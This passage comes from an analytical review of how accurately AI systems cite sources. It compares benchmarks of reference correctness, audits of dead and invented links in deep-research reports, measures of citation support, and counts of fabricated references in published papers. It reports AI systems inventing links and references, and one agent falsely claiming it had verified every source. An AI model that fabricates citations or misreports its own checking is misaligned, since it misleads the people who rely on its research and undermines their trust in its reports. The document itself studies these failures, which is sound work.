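Gemini's overall lead comes almost entirely from the less familiar papers. It consulted a median of eight sources per reference, compared with 50 for GPT-5, so consulting more sources doesn't explain the lead. Accuracy by field ranged from 77.7% in medicine to 86.8% in materials science and quantum computing.

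Rao and Callison-Burch see the 27.7-point drop in accuracy from popular to recent papers as evidence that the models rely heavily on memory even with search on. Their results suggest that this reliance explains only part of the drop. A model is unlikely to remember much about a paper with two citations, yet accuracy fell by just 10.7 points from popular to little-cited papers. It fell another 17 points from little-cited to recent papers, though both groups are obscure.

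The more likely cause of this second drop is that good records of new papers are hard to find online. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for 2026. Its training data ends in October 2024, so it could not have included the records for either group. Journals often post an article before giving it a volume and page numbers, which may be why accuracy fell most for page numbers.

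Without search, accuracy depends heavily on how well known a paper is. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Although this was an open request, Niimi compared the details of each real paper with its true record. The match improved steadily with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). It levelled off at around 1,200 citations, above which GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts, while the model hardly learned publication years. The search-enabled systems, by contrast, gave the right year for 98.7% of popular papers.

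Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, asked 17 smaller open-weight models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the models' scores and the papers' citation counts. This link is much weaker than the one Niimi found, but the two results conflict less than they seem to, because half of the papers had 24 citations or fewer, which left few famous ones for the models to remember. The example of a title question also includes the paper's title, so it doesn't test whether a model remembers it.

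### Why errors cluster

The estimate that independent errors would leave about a fifth of the references fully correct assumed nine fields per reference. The average reference in Rao and Callison-Burch's test had only 8.27 applicable fields (23,103 ÷ 2,793), so a more exact share is

0.836^8.27 ≈ 0.23

or 23%. The actual share was more than twice that. One simple reason for this clustering is that some papers are harder than others. The next table repeats the calculation within each tier, assuming the same number of fields per reference.

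| Tier | Fields correct | Fully correct if errors were independent | Actually fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 92.7% | 53% | 64% |
| Little-cited | 82.0% | 19% | 47% |
| Recent | 65.0% | 3% | 30% |

Combining the tiers gives an expected share of about 30%, still far below the actual 51%. Errors therefore cluster even among papers of similar familiarity, and most strongly among recent ones.

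Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of failure. In wholesale substitution, the system returns the record of a different paper, so most fields are wrong together. In isolated errors, the system finds the right paper but gets one or two fields wrong. They support this distinction with conditional probabilities. When the author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, but when the title was wrong, the author was wrong only 33% of the time. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time.

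Wholesale substitution was very rare, however. Of the 1,372 faulty references, 895 had one or two errors and only 14 had three or more fields labelled as substituted. The other 463 had at least three errors but fewer than three substitutions. Omissions are ten times as common as substitutions, so much of the clustering of errors probably comes from sparse records rather than records of the wrong paper. At the extreme, 23 answers contained no readable reference, and every field in them counted as missing.

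Even returning a different paper can be an understandable mistake. GPT-5 confused a paper on urinary-tract cancer with another by the same first author. The requested paper was probably a conference abstract, because it was one page long and its issue was a numbered supplement. GPT-5 returned a full article instead.

### One surname or all of them

For their main results, Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname. This is very lenient because the prompt already contained that name, so they repeated the comparison, requiring every author's surname to match.

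| System | First surname | All surnames |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| All three | 90.7% | 79.6% |

The starting figure of 90.7% differs slightly from the 91.1% in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. Requiring the right order as well made almost no difference (79.5%).

Of the references that passed the lenient rule, 310 failed the strict one. About a third of those 310 had shortened author lists, 17% included extra authors, and 23% gave mostly different names. The other 27% differed only in how they wrote a name, for example with or without the "Ó" in "Ó Séaghdha". Accepting these would raise the strict score to about 82.6%, which is probably the fairest estimate of how often the systems got the full author list right.

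The stricter rule would also lower the share of fully correct references. The share would fall from 50.9% to 39.8% if all 310 were correct in every other field, but some had other errors, so the actual share would be between those two figures.

### Long requests and later models

Asking for several records at once makes the task harder. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three systems the titles of 3, 5 or 10 computer science preprints and asked for a reference for each in a single answer. They used the ordinary web versions, with search available, and counted an answer as a failure if even one reference was wrong, incomplete or missing. The numbers in brackets are their results converted to a failure rate per reference, assuming references fail independently.

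| System | 3 papers | 5 papers | 10 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% (1%) | 18% (4%) | 98% (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 9% (3%) | 26% (6%) | 78% (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% (1%) | 13% (3%) | 48% (6%) |

The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the decline, but the failure rate per reference still rises several-fold. GPT-5 usually failed by returning fewer references than requested. Gemini returned the full number, but 35% of its ten-paper answers contained a preprint number that belonged to another paper. Preprints have no volume, issue or page numbers to get wrong, so the low failure rates for three papers don't mean that these systems were better than the ones in the 931-paper test.

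*GIScholarBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) included a newer model. It asked the web versions of ChatGPT 5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 for the DOIs of 10,865 papers on geographic information science. ChatGPT did best, finding the right DOI for 61% of the papers when the prompt gave little more than the title, and for 87% when it also included the abstract and keywords. An answer counted as correct if the true DOI appeared anywhere in it, so a system could list several DOIs and still be marked correct. Few answers stated that the model could not find a DOI, whereas the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test left out about one DOI in six.

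These scores still show how much search has helped. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test from Moses Boudourides's *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) in which GPT-4.1-mini, without search, reproduced almost none of the DOIs of 50 publications about COVID-19. The model also had to list papers that cited each publication. It named 53, none of which matched a real citing record.

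### Repairing references from publishers' records

Rao and Callison-Burch also wrote a small program, clibib, to correct the references. It takes a DOI, preprint number, link or title and fetches the matching record from Zotero's server or Crossref, without using a language model. They tested two ways of combining it with the models.

In the single-stage version, the model had web search and clibib at the same time, and had to find the paper's DOI or link, look up the record and write the reference. In the two-stage version, a program looked up the record for the model's original reference, and the model then compared the two without tools. If the titles matched, the model was told to replace its own values with the record's, keeping its own only where the record had none.

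| Result | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | GPT-5, Claude | All three |
| Fields correct, before and after | 80.9% → 85.3% | 83.6% → 91.5% |
| Errors corrected | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct fields made wrong | 4.8% | 0.8% |

The two-stage version raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. GPT-5 and Claude each did better with two stages than with one. Gemini is missing from the single-stage test because Google's interface did not allow both tools at once. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the two-stage advantage to the fact that a model that only has to compare two records is less likely to lose or alter a field than one that is also searching.

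The two-stage version had an advantage in this comparison because the program looked up each paper using the link or DOI stored in the benchmark, while in the single-stage version the model had to find one itself. The stored identifier removes the risk of fetching the wrong paper's record, which may explain why GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of its substituted fields with two stages but only 15.1% with one. Someone who knows only a title would not have this advantage, and title searches can return incomplete or incorrect matches, according to the tool's documentation on PyPI (*clibib*).

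Zotero's server supplied both the corrections and much of the answer key, so a mistake in its records would count as correct. Rao and Callison-Burch reply that the gains were larger in the three fields where they had compared the key with another database, DBLP, than in materials science (9.8 points against 2.8). This is somewhat reassuring, but DBLP had records for only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers first sampled, so most of the key in that field had no independent check either.

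### Letting the database write the reference

A model can still miscopy a record in its context. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) tested what happens when the model only chooses the paper and a program writes the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 papers from DBLP using deliberately vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It tried each paper in three set-ups, and Szeider ran the whole experiment three times.

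| Outcome | Web search only | Model copies from DBLP | Program exports from DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reference | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or abbreviated names | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Shortened author list | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Giving the model access to DBLP helped it find papers, but not write complete references. When it found the right paper, 55% of its references were perfect with web search and 56% when it copied from DBLP. Its errors with DBLP were all omissions, while with web search it sometimes invented page numbers or changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one, such as "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

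When the program exported the record, every reference to the right paper was perfect, as the design guaranteed, because both the record and the answer key came from DBLP. The remaining failures came from descriptions that fitted more than one paper or were too vague to lead to any. Szeider suggests that the model could ask the user which paper they meant.

To export a record, the model passes the paper's DBLP identifier to the tool as soon as it finds the paper, so it doesn't have to recall the identifier later. According to the tool's current documentation, PyPI's *MCP-DBLP*, the DBLP website now blocks automated programs. The tool therefore searches a local copy of the database, which has a new release each month, and can't export papers that DBLP has added since the installed release.

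## Audits of links and claims in deep-research reports

Exporting a database record works for scholarly papers, but deep-research reports also cite many ordinary web pages, which have no such record. These citations are usually links next to claims. An audit can check whether the link leads to a page and whether that page supports the claim. The two checks often give very different results.

### Dead, stale and invented links

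Rao and colleagues published an audit of links from two datasets in April 2026. The first contains 53,090 web addresses from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has answers from 23 AI systems to 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The ten systems with published rates supplied only 23,269 of these addresses, so 53,090 seems to be the total for all 23. The second contains 168,021 addresses from three search-enabled models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

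A program requested each address. Rao and colleagues counted a link as dead if the server returned an error, or if the connection failed or timed out. They did not count error 403 ("forbidden"), which often means that a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, and classed a link as stale if it had an archived copy from any date and as invented if it had none.

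The table gives the results for the first dataset.

| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
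| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The excluded systems include three, among them the Doubao deep-research agent, whose links were all classed as invented. Rao and colleagues suspected that these three had not really searched the web. If so, the comparison leaves out the systems with the highest rates of invented links. But the test for dead links also gave no usable result for these three, so the test may be faulty.

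### Do agents invent more links?

Rao and colleagues report that deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for search-enabled models. The 10.7% rate comes from only two agents, and Gemini's supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 links and about 91% of the invented ones. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, below the average for the search-enabled models. That fits the physics test, in which ChatGPT Deep Research fabricated no references.

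Comparing products from the same company is more informative. Google's agent invented links nearly three times as often as Google's search-enabled models. OpenAI's agent did so less often than the company's four search-enabled models, at 3.5% compared with 5.4% to 8.8%. The data show that one agent had a serious problem in spring 2025, but they don't establish that agents in general invent more links. Rao and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁵¹, but testing more links from the same two agents can't show how a third would behave.

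Both agents did have more dead links than any of the search-enabled models, but about two-thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links were stale.

The number of invented links in a report depends on how many links it has as well as the share that are invented. An average report from Gemini's agent had 113 links, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, between one and two of them invented. GPT-4.1 gave about three links per answer, which works out to roughly one invented link in every six answers. Rao and colleagues suggest that systems that cite more may be less reliable per link. The pattern isn't clear, though, since OpenAI's agent gave at least ten times as many links as OpenAI's search-enabled models and invented a smaller share.

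None of the dead links from the four GPT models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models did not get those addresses from search results. But there were only about 110 such links, and an address from search results could also lack an archived copy if it was altered. If software adds a tracking code to a link, for example, the archive may hold the page only under its original address.

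For the second dataset, Rao and colleagues give only dead-link rates: 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three models, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, Claude's rate was 17.4% and Gemini's was 5.3%. Reddit supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links, and Rao and colleagues counted all of these as working because Reddit limits automated checks. Excluding them would raise GPT-5.1's rate to 10.4%, above Claude's 9.4%.

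These addresses came from the records of the companies' search tools, which can include pages the answer never cites, so the rates may reflect the state of the search indexes more than what the models wrote.

### Errors in both directions

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds. This doesn't follow from their method, because some errors make the rate too high and others make it too low.

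| What happened | Result of the test | Effect on the invented-link rate |
|---|---|---|
| A real page disappeared before the archive saved it | Invented | Too high |
| A real page's server was down during the test, and the archive has no copy | Invented | Too high |
| The address is invented, but the site shows a general page instead of an error | Working | Too low |
| The address is invented, but the site blocks automated visitors | Not dead | Too low |
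| The address is invented, but the archive once saved an error page or redirect there | Stale | Too low |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge the first error but still include it in their argument that the rates are lower bounds. They also cite an audit of 600 links from the second dataset that an automated check had failed to settle. They reopened these links with software that behaves like an ordinary browser and judged 89% not to be dead. But in most of those cases the browser reached a paywall or a blocking page, which shows that the site works but not that the particular page exists.

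Gaps in the archive could make real pages look invented. If OpenAI's agent invented no links, its dead links would all be real pages, and the archive would have saved 65% of them (6.6 ÷ 10.1). That is plausible, and the share for the two Claude models is similar, at about 62%, so these three systems may have invented very few links. If Gemini's agent invented none, the archive would have saved only 28% of its dead pages. Gaps in the archive are much less likely to explain that result, unless the agent cited far more obscure pages than the others.

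Some links probably also died after the agents cited them. Du and colleagues collected the two agents' reports in April and early May 2025, almost a year before Rao and colleagues published their results.

### Letting models check their own links

In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program called urlhealth. It tests an address, looks it up in the archive if the page is missing, and labels it working, stale, likely invented or unknown. It counts a link as dead only if the server returns the code 404 ("not found"), and it labels most other failures unknown. The models answered 435 questions from the second dataset and could replace bad links and check again.

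| Model | Dead before | Dead after | Unknown after | Estimated dead links among the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.2% |

The share of links that the program found to be dead fell below 1% for all three models, but it couldn't tell whether another 10% to 20% were dead. The last column estimates how many of these unknown links were dead, using the share that the browser audit found for each model (between 8.5% and 13.5%). The estimate is rough because the audit covered links from before the repair. Still, it suggests that the unknown links include more dead ones than the program found, and that the true rate after repair was between 1.5% and 3%.

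GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is nearly twice its rate in the full dataset, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of failure as dead, so the 26-fold improvement may be exaggerated. A separate breakdown also raises doubts, because it classes 0.6% of the model's links as stale and 1.8% as likely invented, for a total of 2.4%. However, that breakdown covers every link the model proposed, which may include some that it later dropped.

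In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the urlhealth tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, the model's answers still contained 48 invented links, and 7.5% of its links were dead.

### How an audit matches claims to sources

To check support, auditors split a report into claims and match each claim to its link. They then fetch the linked page and have a judge, usually a language model, decide whether it supports the claim. Suppose a report gives the share of references that GPT-4 invented as 18% and links to Walters and Wilder's paper. The judge should accept this citation. If the report instead gave 55%, the paper's figure for GPT-3.5, the link would still work and the paper would still be relevant, but it would not support the claim.

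Du and colleagues designed a widely used version of this check, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still follows. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists each claim with its link, merges repeated claims that cite the same page, and compares each claim with the page's text. The main score is

citation accuracy = supported claim–link pairs ÷ all claim–link pairs

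Du and colleagues calculate this for each report and average it over the 100 tasks. A report without any pairs scores zero.

They compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "supported" verdicts and 92% of the "not supported" ones. Errors of that size would change the scores below by only two or three points.

| Agent, April–May 2025 | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
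|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |

The search-enabled models ranged more widely, from 39% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94% for the two Claude models.

Rao and colleagues tested the links in these same reports, so the two sets of results can be combined. They point out that a support check assumes the cited pages can be opened. Du and colleagues' published definition doesn't cover pairs whose page won't open. If they left such pairs out, the accuracy scores ignore invented links. Counting those links as failures would lower Gemini's score to about 71% (81.4% of the 86.7% of links that were not invented) and OpenAI's to about 75% (78.0% of 96.5%), putting OpenAI's agent ahead. This estimate assumes invented links have as many claims attached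 to them as real ones.

### Claims without a supporting source

Citation accuracy covers only the claims that have citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, also measured how many statements lack support. They compared each statement with every source the system listed, even sources it had not cited for that statement. Two of their eight measures are

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

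unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

In their worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, so its citation accuracy is 57%. One of its six relevant statements has no support in any source, so 17% are unsupported. The next table gives results from August 2025 on 303 questions, more than half of them on debated topics.

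| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

A system can cite quite accurately and still leave most of its answer without evidence. You.com's agent has the second-best citation accuracy, but three-quarters of its relevant statements are not supported by any source it lists.

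The exact numbers should be read with caution. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text, and the paper's headline range of 40–80% seems to use the lower number. GPT-5 Deep Research has three other scores of exactly 87.5%, which is 100% minus its 12.5% for unsupported statements, an odd coincidence across 303 questions. The judge's verdicts matched human ones only moderately, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 cases. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages that would not open, so an invented link would not lower a system's citation accuracy.

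*ResearcherBench* (2025) measures the accuracy of citations separately from the share of claims that have a citation. For OpenAI Deep Research, the cited source supported 84% of the claims that had citations, but only 34% of all claims had one. The corresponding figures were 86% and 59% for Gemini's agent, and 85% and 56% for Perplexity's.

In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied claims to particular sources. A score near zero can therefore mean missing citations rather than false ones.

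### Newer models and longer searches

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including several from 2026, in the same agent set-up. It scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim.

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
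| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

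The three open-weight models often failed to produce a report with citations. When they succeeded, the cited sources supported between 24% and 51% of the claims.

Onweller and colleagues counted blocked pages as failures but still found that links worked much more often than in the 2025 reports that Rao and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks. Support for the cited claims did not improve in the same way, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored lower on it than the earlier GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

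The support scores are probably too low, because the pairing rule is strict. When a paragraph has one link at the end, the rule applies it to every preceding sentence without a citation, though the writer may have meant it only for the last one. Claims also fail when the judge is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often its verdicts matched their own.

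The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper mentions. The published success rates, such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%, fit 30 questions per model, not 130.

In another experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times an agent could call its tools, from 2 to 150. As the number increased, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the pages were still on topic. They conclude that too much material makes it harder for a model to report facts accurately.

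That may be right, but a report based on two tool calls cites few pages, so the high starting scores probably depend on few citations. Longer searches may also produce longer reports with more uncited sentences, which the pairing rule would attribute to the nearest link. The fall for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss, but its size is uncertain.

### One agent, five scores

Even the same measure can give very different results. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025), experts rewrote Du and colleagues' 100 tasks as longer, more demanding prompts. Citation accuracy was 66% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57% for Gemini's agent and 5% for Perplexity's.

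Perplexity's 5% citation accuracy is hard to believe, because its reports averaged 29 supported citations, which at that rate would normally require more than 500 citations per report. A fault in extracting or averaging the citations seems more likely.

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a system in the same study that listed 24 references. The system claimed to have verified every source, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research.

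*DRACO* (2026) instead scores reports against criteria written by experts. Its 100 tasks come from requests that people made to Perplexity's agent. Each task has about 39 criteria, and on average about five of these concern citations, mostly whether the report cites the right primary documents. A language model decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, after deductions for faults. A report can lose points for omitting an important company filing even if all its citations are correct.

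For citation quality, Perplexity's agent scored 64.6% running on Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.5% on Opus 4.5. Gemini's agent scored 51.5%, OpenAI's o3 agent 45.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini agent 42.5%. With ordinary search tools, Opus 4.6 scored 56.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 42.1%.

Perplexity created this benchmark, and its own agent ranked first, although the task selection partly worked against it. The original requests came from users who had shown dissatisfaction with the agent, and experts revised the criteria for any task on which it scored above 90%. The choice of judge affects the scores much more than the ranking. The leading system's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, but the top four systems kept the same order.

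The table compares the citation scores of three agents. The underlying models differ between columns, and the last column is a share of points, not of citations.

| Agent | Du and colleagues | *ResearcherBench* | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | OPPO AI Agent Team | *DRACO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% | 84% | 79% | 66% | 46% |
| Gemini | 81% | 86% | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| Perplexity | 90% | 85% | 58% | 5% | 65% |

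Each agent comes first in at least one column, so none of these scores can settle which agent cites best.

### A made-up report with 100 citations

Suppose two agents each write a report with 100 citations, one for each claim. Agent A invents five of the links, and agent B invents 25.

| What the link leads to | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A page that supports the claim | 60 | 46 |
| A page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim | 20 | 15 |
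| A page on another topic | 5 | 4 |
| A real page that blocks automated visitors | 7 | 7 |
| Nothing, because the page has gone (stale) | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing, because the page never existed (invented) | 5 | 25 |

An auditor could report any of these results:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Working links, counting blocked pages as failures | 85% | 65% |
| Working links, counting blocked pages as working | 92% | 72% |
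| Invented links | 5% | 25% |
| Right topic, among pages that open | 94% | 94% |
| Claim supported, among pages that open | 71% | 71% |
| Claim confirmed, among all 100 citations | 60% | 46% |

Onweller and colleagues count links as in the first row, and Rao and colleagues count them as in the second. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate citation accuracy as the support score among pages that open, which is 71% for both agents. This score leaves out B's 20 extra invented pages because the judge only assesses pages that open.

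Counting every unconfirmed citation as a failure shows the difference between the agents, but it also penalizes citations to blocked pages, some of which may support the claims. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for business research, takes a middle approach and counts a claim as unfactual if its source doesn't exist or if it has no citation.

Repairing links can lower the support score. If agent A replaced its eight dead links with working pages that didn't support the claims, 93 pages would open instead of 85. The rate of working links would rise to 93% or 100%, depending on how one counts blocked pages. But the support score among pages that open would drop from 71% to 65%, and readers could still confirm only 60 claims from those pages.

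## Fabricated references in published papers and how venues respond

Authors, reviewers and editors can check a paper's references before publication, so fewer invented references should reach print than chatbots produce. Several teams have searched papers and preprints for invented references. One team estimated a total from 111 million references, while others checked a few hundred or a few thousand suspicious ones by hand. All of them found invented references in a small share of papers, and the teams that tracked this share over time found that it rose in 2025.

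### An estimate from 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest audits. It covers references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). From PubMed Central, it includes a random tenth of the papers published since 2020.

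Their program looked up the titles in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected misread titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real references fail every such search, and the rate of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as a baseline and count only the excess above it:

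excess = unmatched references − baseline rate × all references

Suppose an archive's papers from 2021 contain 100,000 references, of which 1,000 (1%) have no match, and its papers from 2025 contain 200,000, of which 2,600 have no match. At the 2021 rate, 2,000 of the 2025 references would have no match, so the excess is 600.

This gives a total but doesn't show which references were invented. The 600 can't be told apart from the other 2,000, so we know only that each of the 2,600 has a 23% chance (600 ÷ 2,600) of belonging to the excess. Zhao and colleagues use probabilities like this when they compare authors whose papers are affected with other authors.

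| Archive | Excess rate, August 2025 | Excess references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for the year, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central. That portion was apparently scaled up from the one-tenth sample, which would multiply any error in the sample's count by ten.

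The two SSRN numbers are hard to reconcile. Together they imply about 40,000 references in August, but the SSRN collection averages nearly 400,000 a month if it covers the same period as the arXiv data. Either the August data were incomplete or one of the numbers is wrong by a factor of about ten.

The method also assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without AI. If authors in the example had started citing more works that the indexes miss, raising the true baseline to 1.1%, the excess would be 400 instead of 600. Indexing delays could have a similar effect, because works cited in 2025 have had only months to enter the indexes, compared with years for works cited in 2021. Zhao and colleagues report that their results held up in sensitivity tests.

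Other evidence links the excess to AI. It was higher in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that the problem is spread across many authors rather than confined to a few who post papers full of invented sources. Small teams and less experienced authors had higher rates. The last authors of affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors of comparable papers.

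### A hand count in computing education

*Testing Our Foundations* instead gives a verdict on each suspicious reference. It audited 113,588 references in 5,225 computing-education papers published from 2021 to early 2026 and narrowed them to 464 candidates. In 225 of these, the title matched a publication from the ACM, a large computing society, but the authors did not. The other 239 named a computing-education venue, but their titles had no match.

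After repeated searches, the reviewers confirmed that 30 of the 464 references contained fabricated details. These 30 appeared in 14 papers, one of which had seven. Thirteen of the references matched no publication. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some invented or wrongly credited authors.

One of the hybrids gives the correct title, conference and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a real 2023 paper, but credits it to three well-known researchers who did not write it. Zhao and colleagues' program would match this reference by its title and so would not count it as an error.

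Zhao and colleagues consider hybrids relatively minor, but in computing education they made up more than half of the confirmed total. Adding hybrids in the same proportion everywhere would raise the estimate of 146,932 to about 339,000 (146,932 × 30 ÷ 13). That is probably too high, because the computing-education audit searched more widely for hybrids than for invented titles. It checked the author names in every reference that matched an ACM publication, but looked for invented titles only among references that named a computing-education venue, so it would have missed an invented psychology article.

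Most of the suspicious references turned out to be harmless. The first automatic comparison had flagged 1,278 references for mismatched authors. In 450 of these, the program had matched the reference to the wrong work, for example by linking a blog post to an ACM paper with a similar title. Reviewers classified the other 828:

| What the reviewers found | References |
|---|---|
| Error in ACM's data, with the printed reference correct | 229 |
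| Missing, added, reordered or possibly invented authors | 225 |
| Acceptable variant of a real reference | 188 |
| Committee or working-group report, which people cite in many forms | 150 |
| Typing error or similar human slip | 22 |
| Unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

The largest group consists of errors that were not in the papers. In ACM's data, for instance, the name "Chesñevar" became "Ches nevar", and some references lost an "et al." that appeared in print. Only the 225 references in the second row joined the final candidates. Most often, these references left out authors, and one listed only four of a paper's six.

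All 30 confirmed fabricated references came from papers published in 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Counts at AI and language conferences

Three other audits cover AI, security and language-technology conferences. The table gives the share of papers with at least one bad reference.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Affected papers |
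|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, analysed by Ansari | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Probable hallucination, confirmed by GPTZero's staff | 53 (1.1%) |
| Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters* | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security venues | Untraceable work or wrong title | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |

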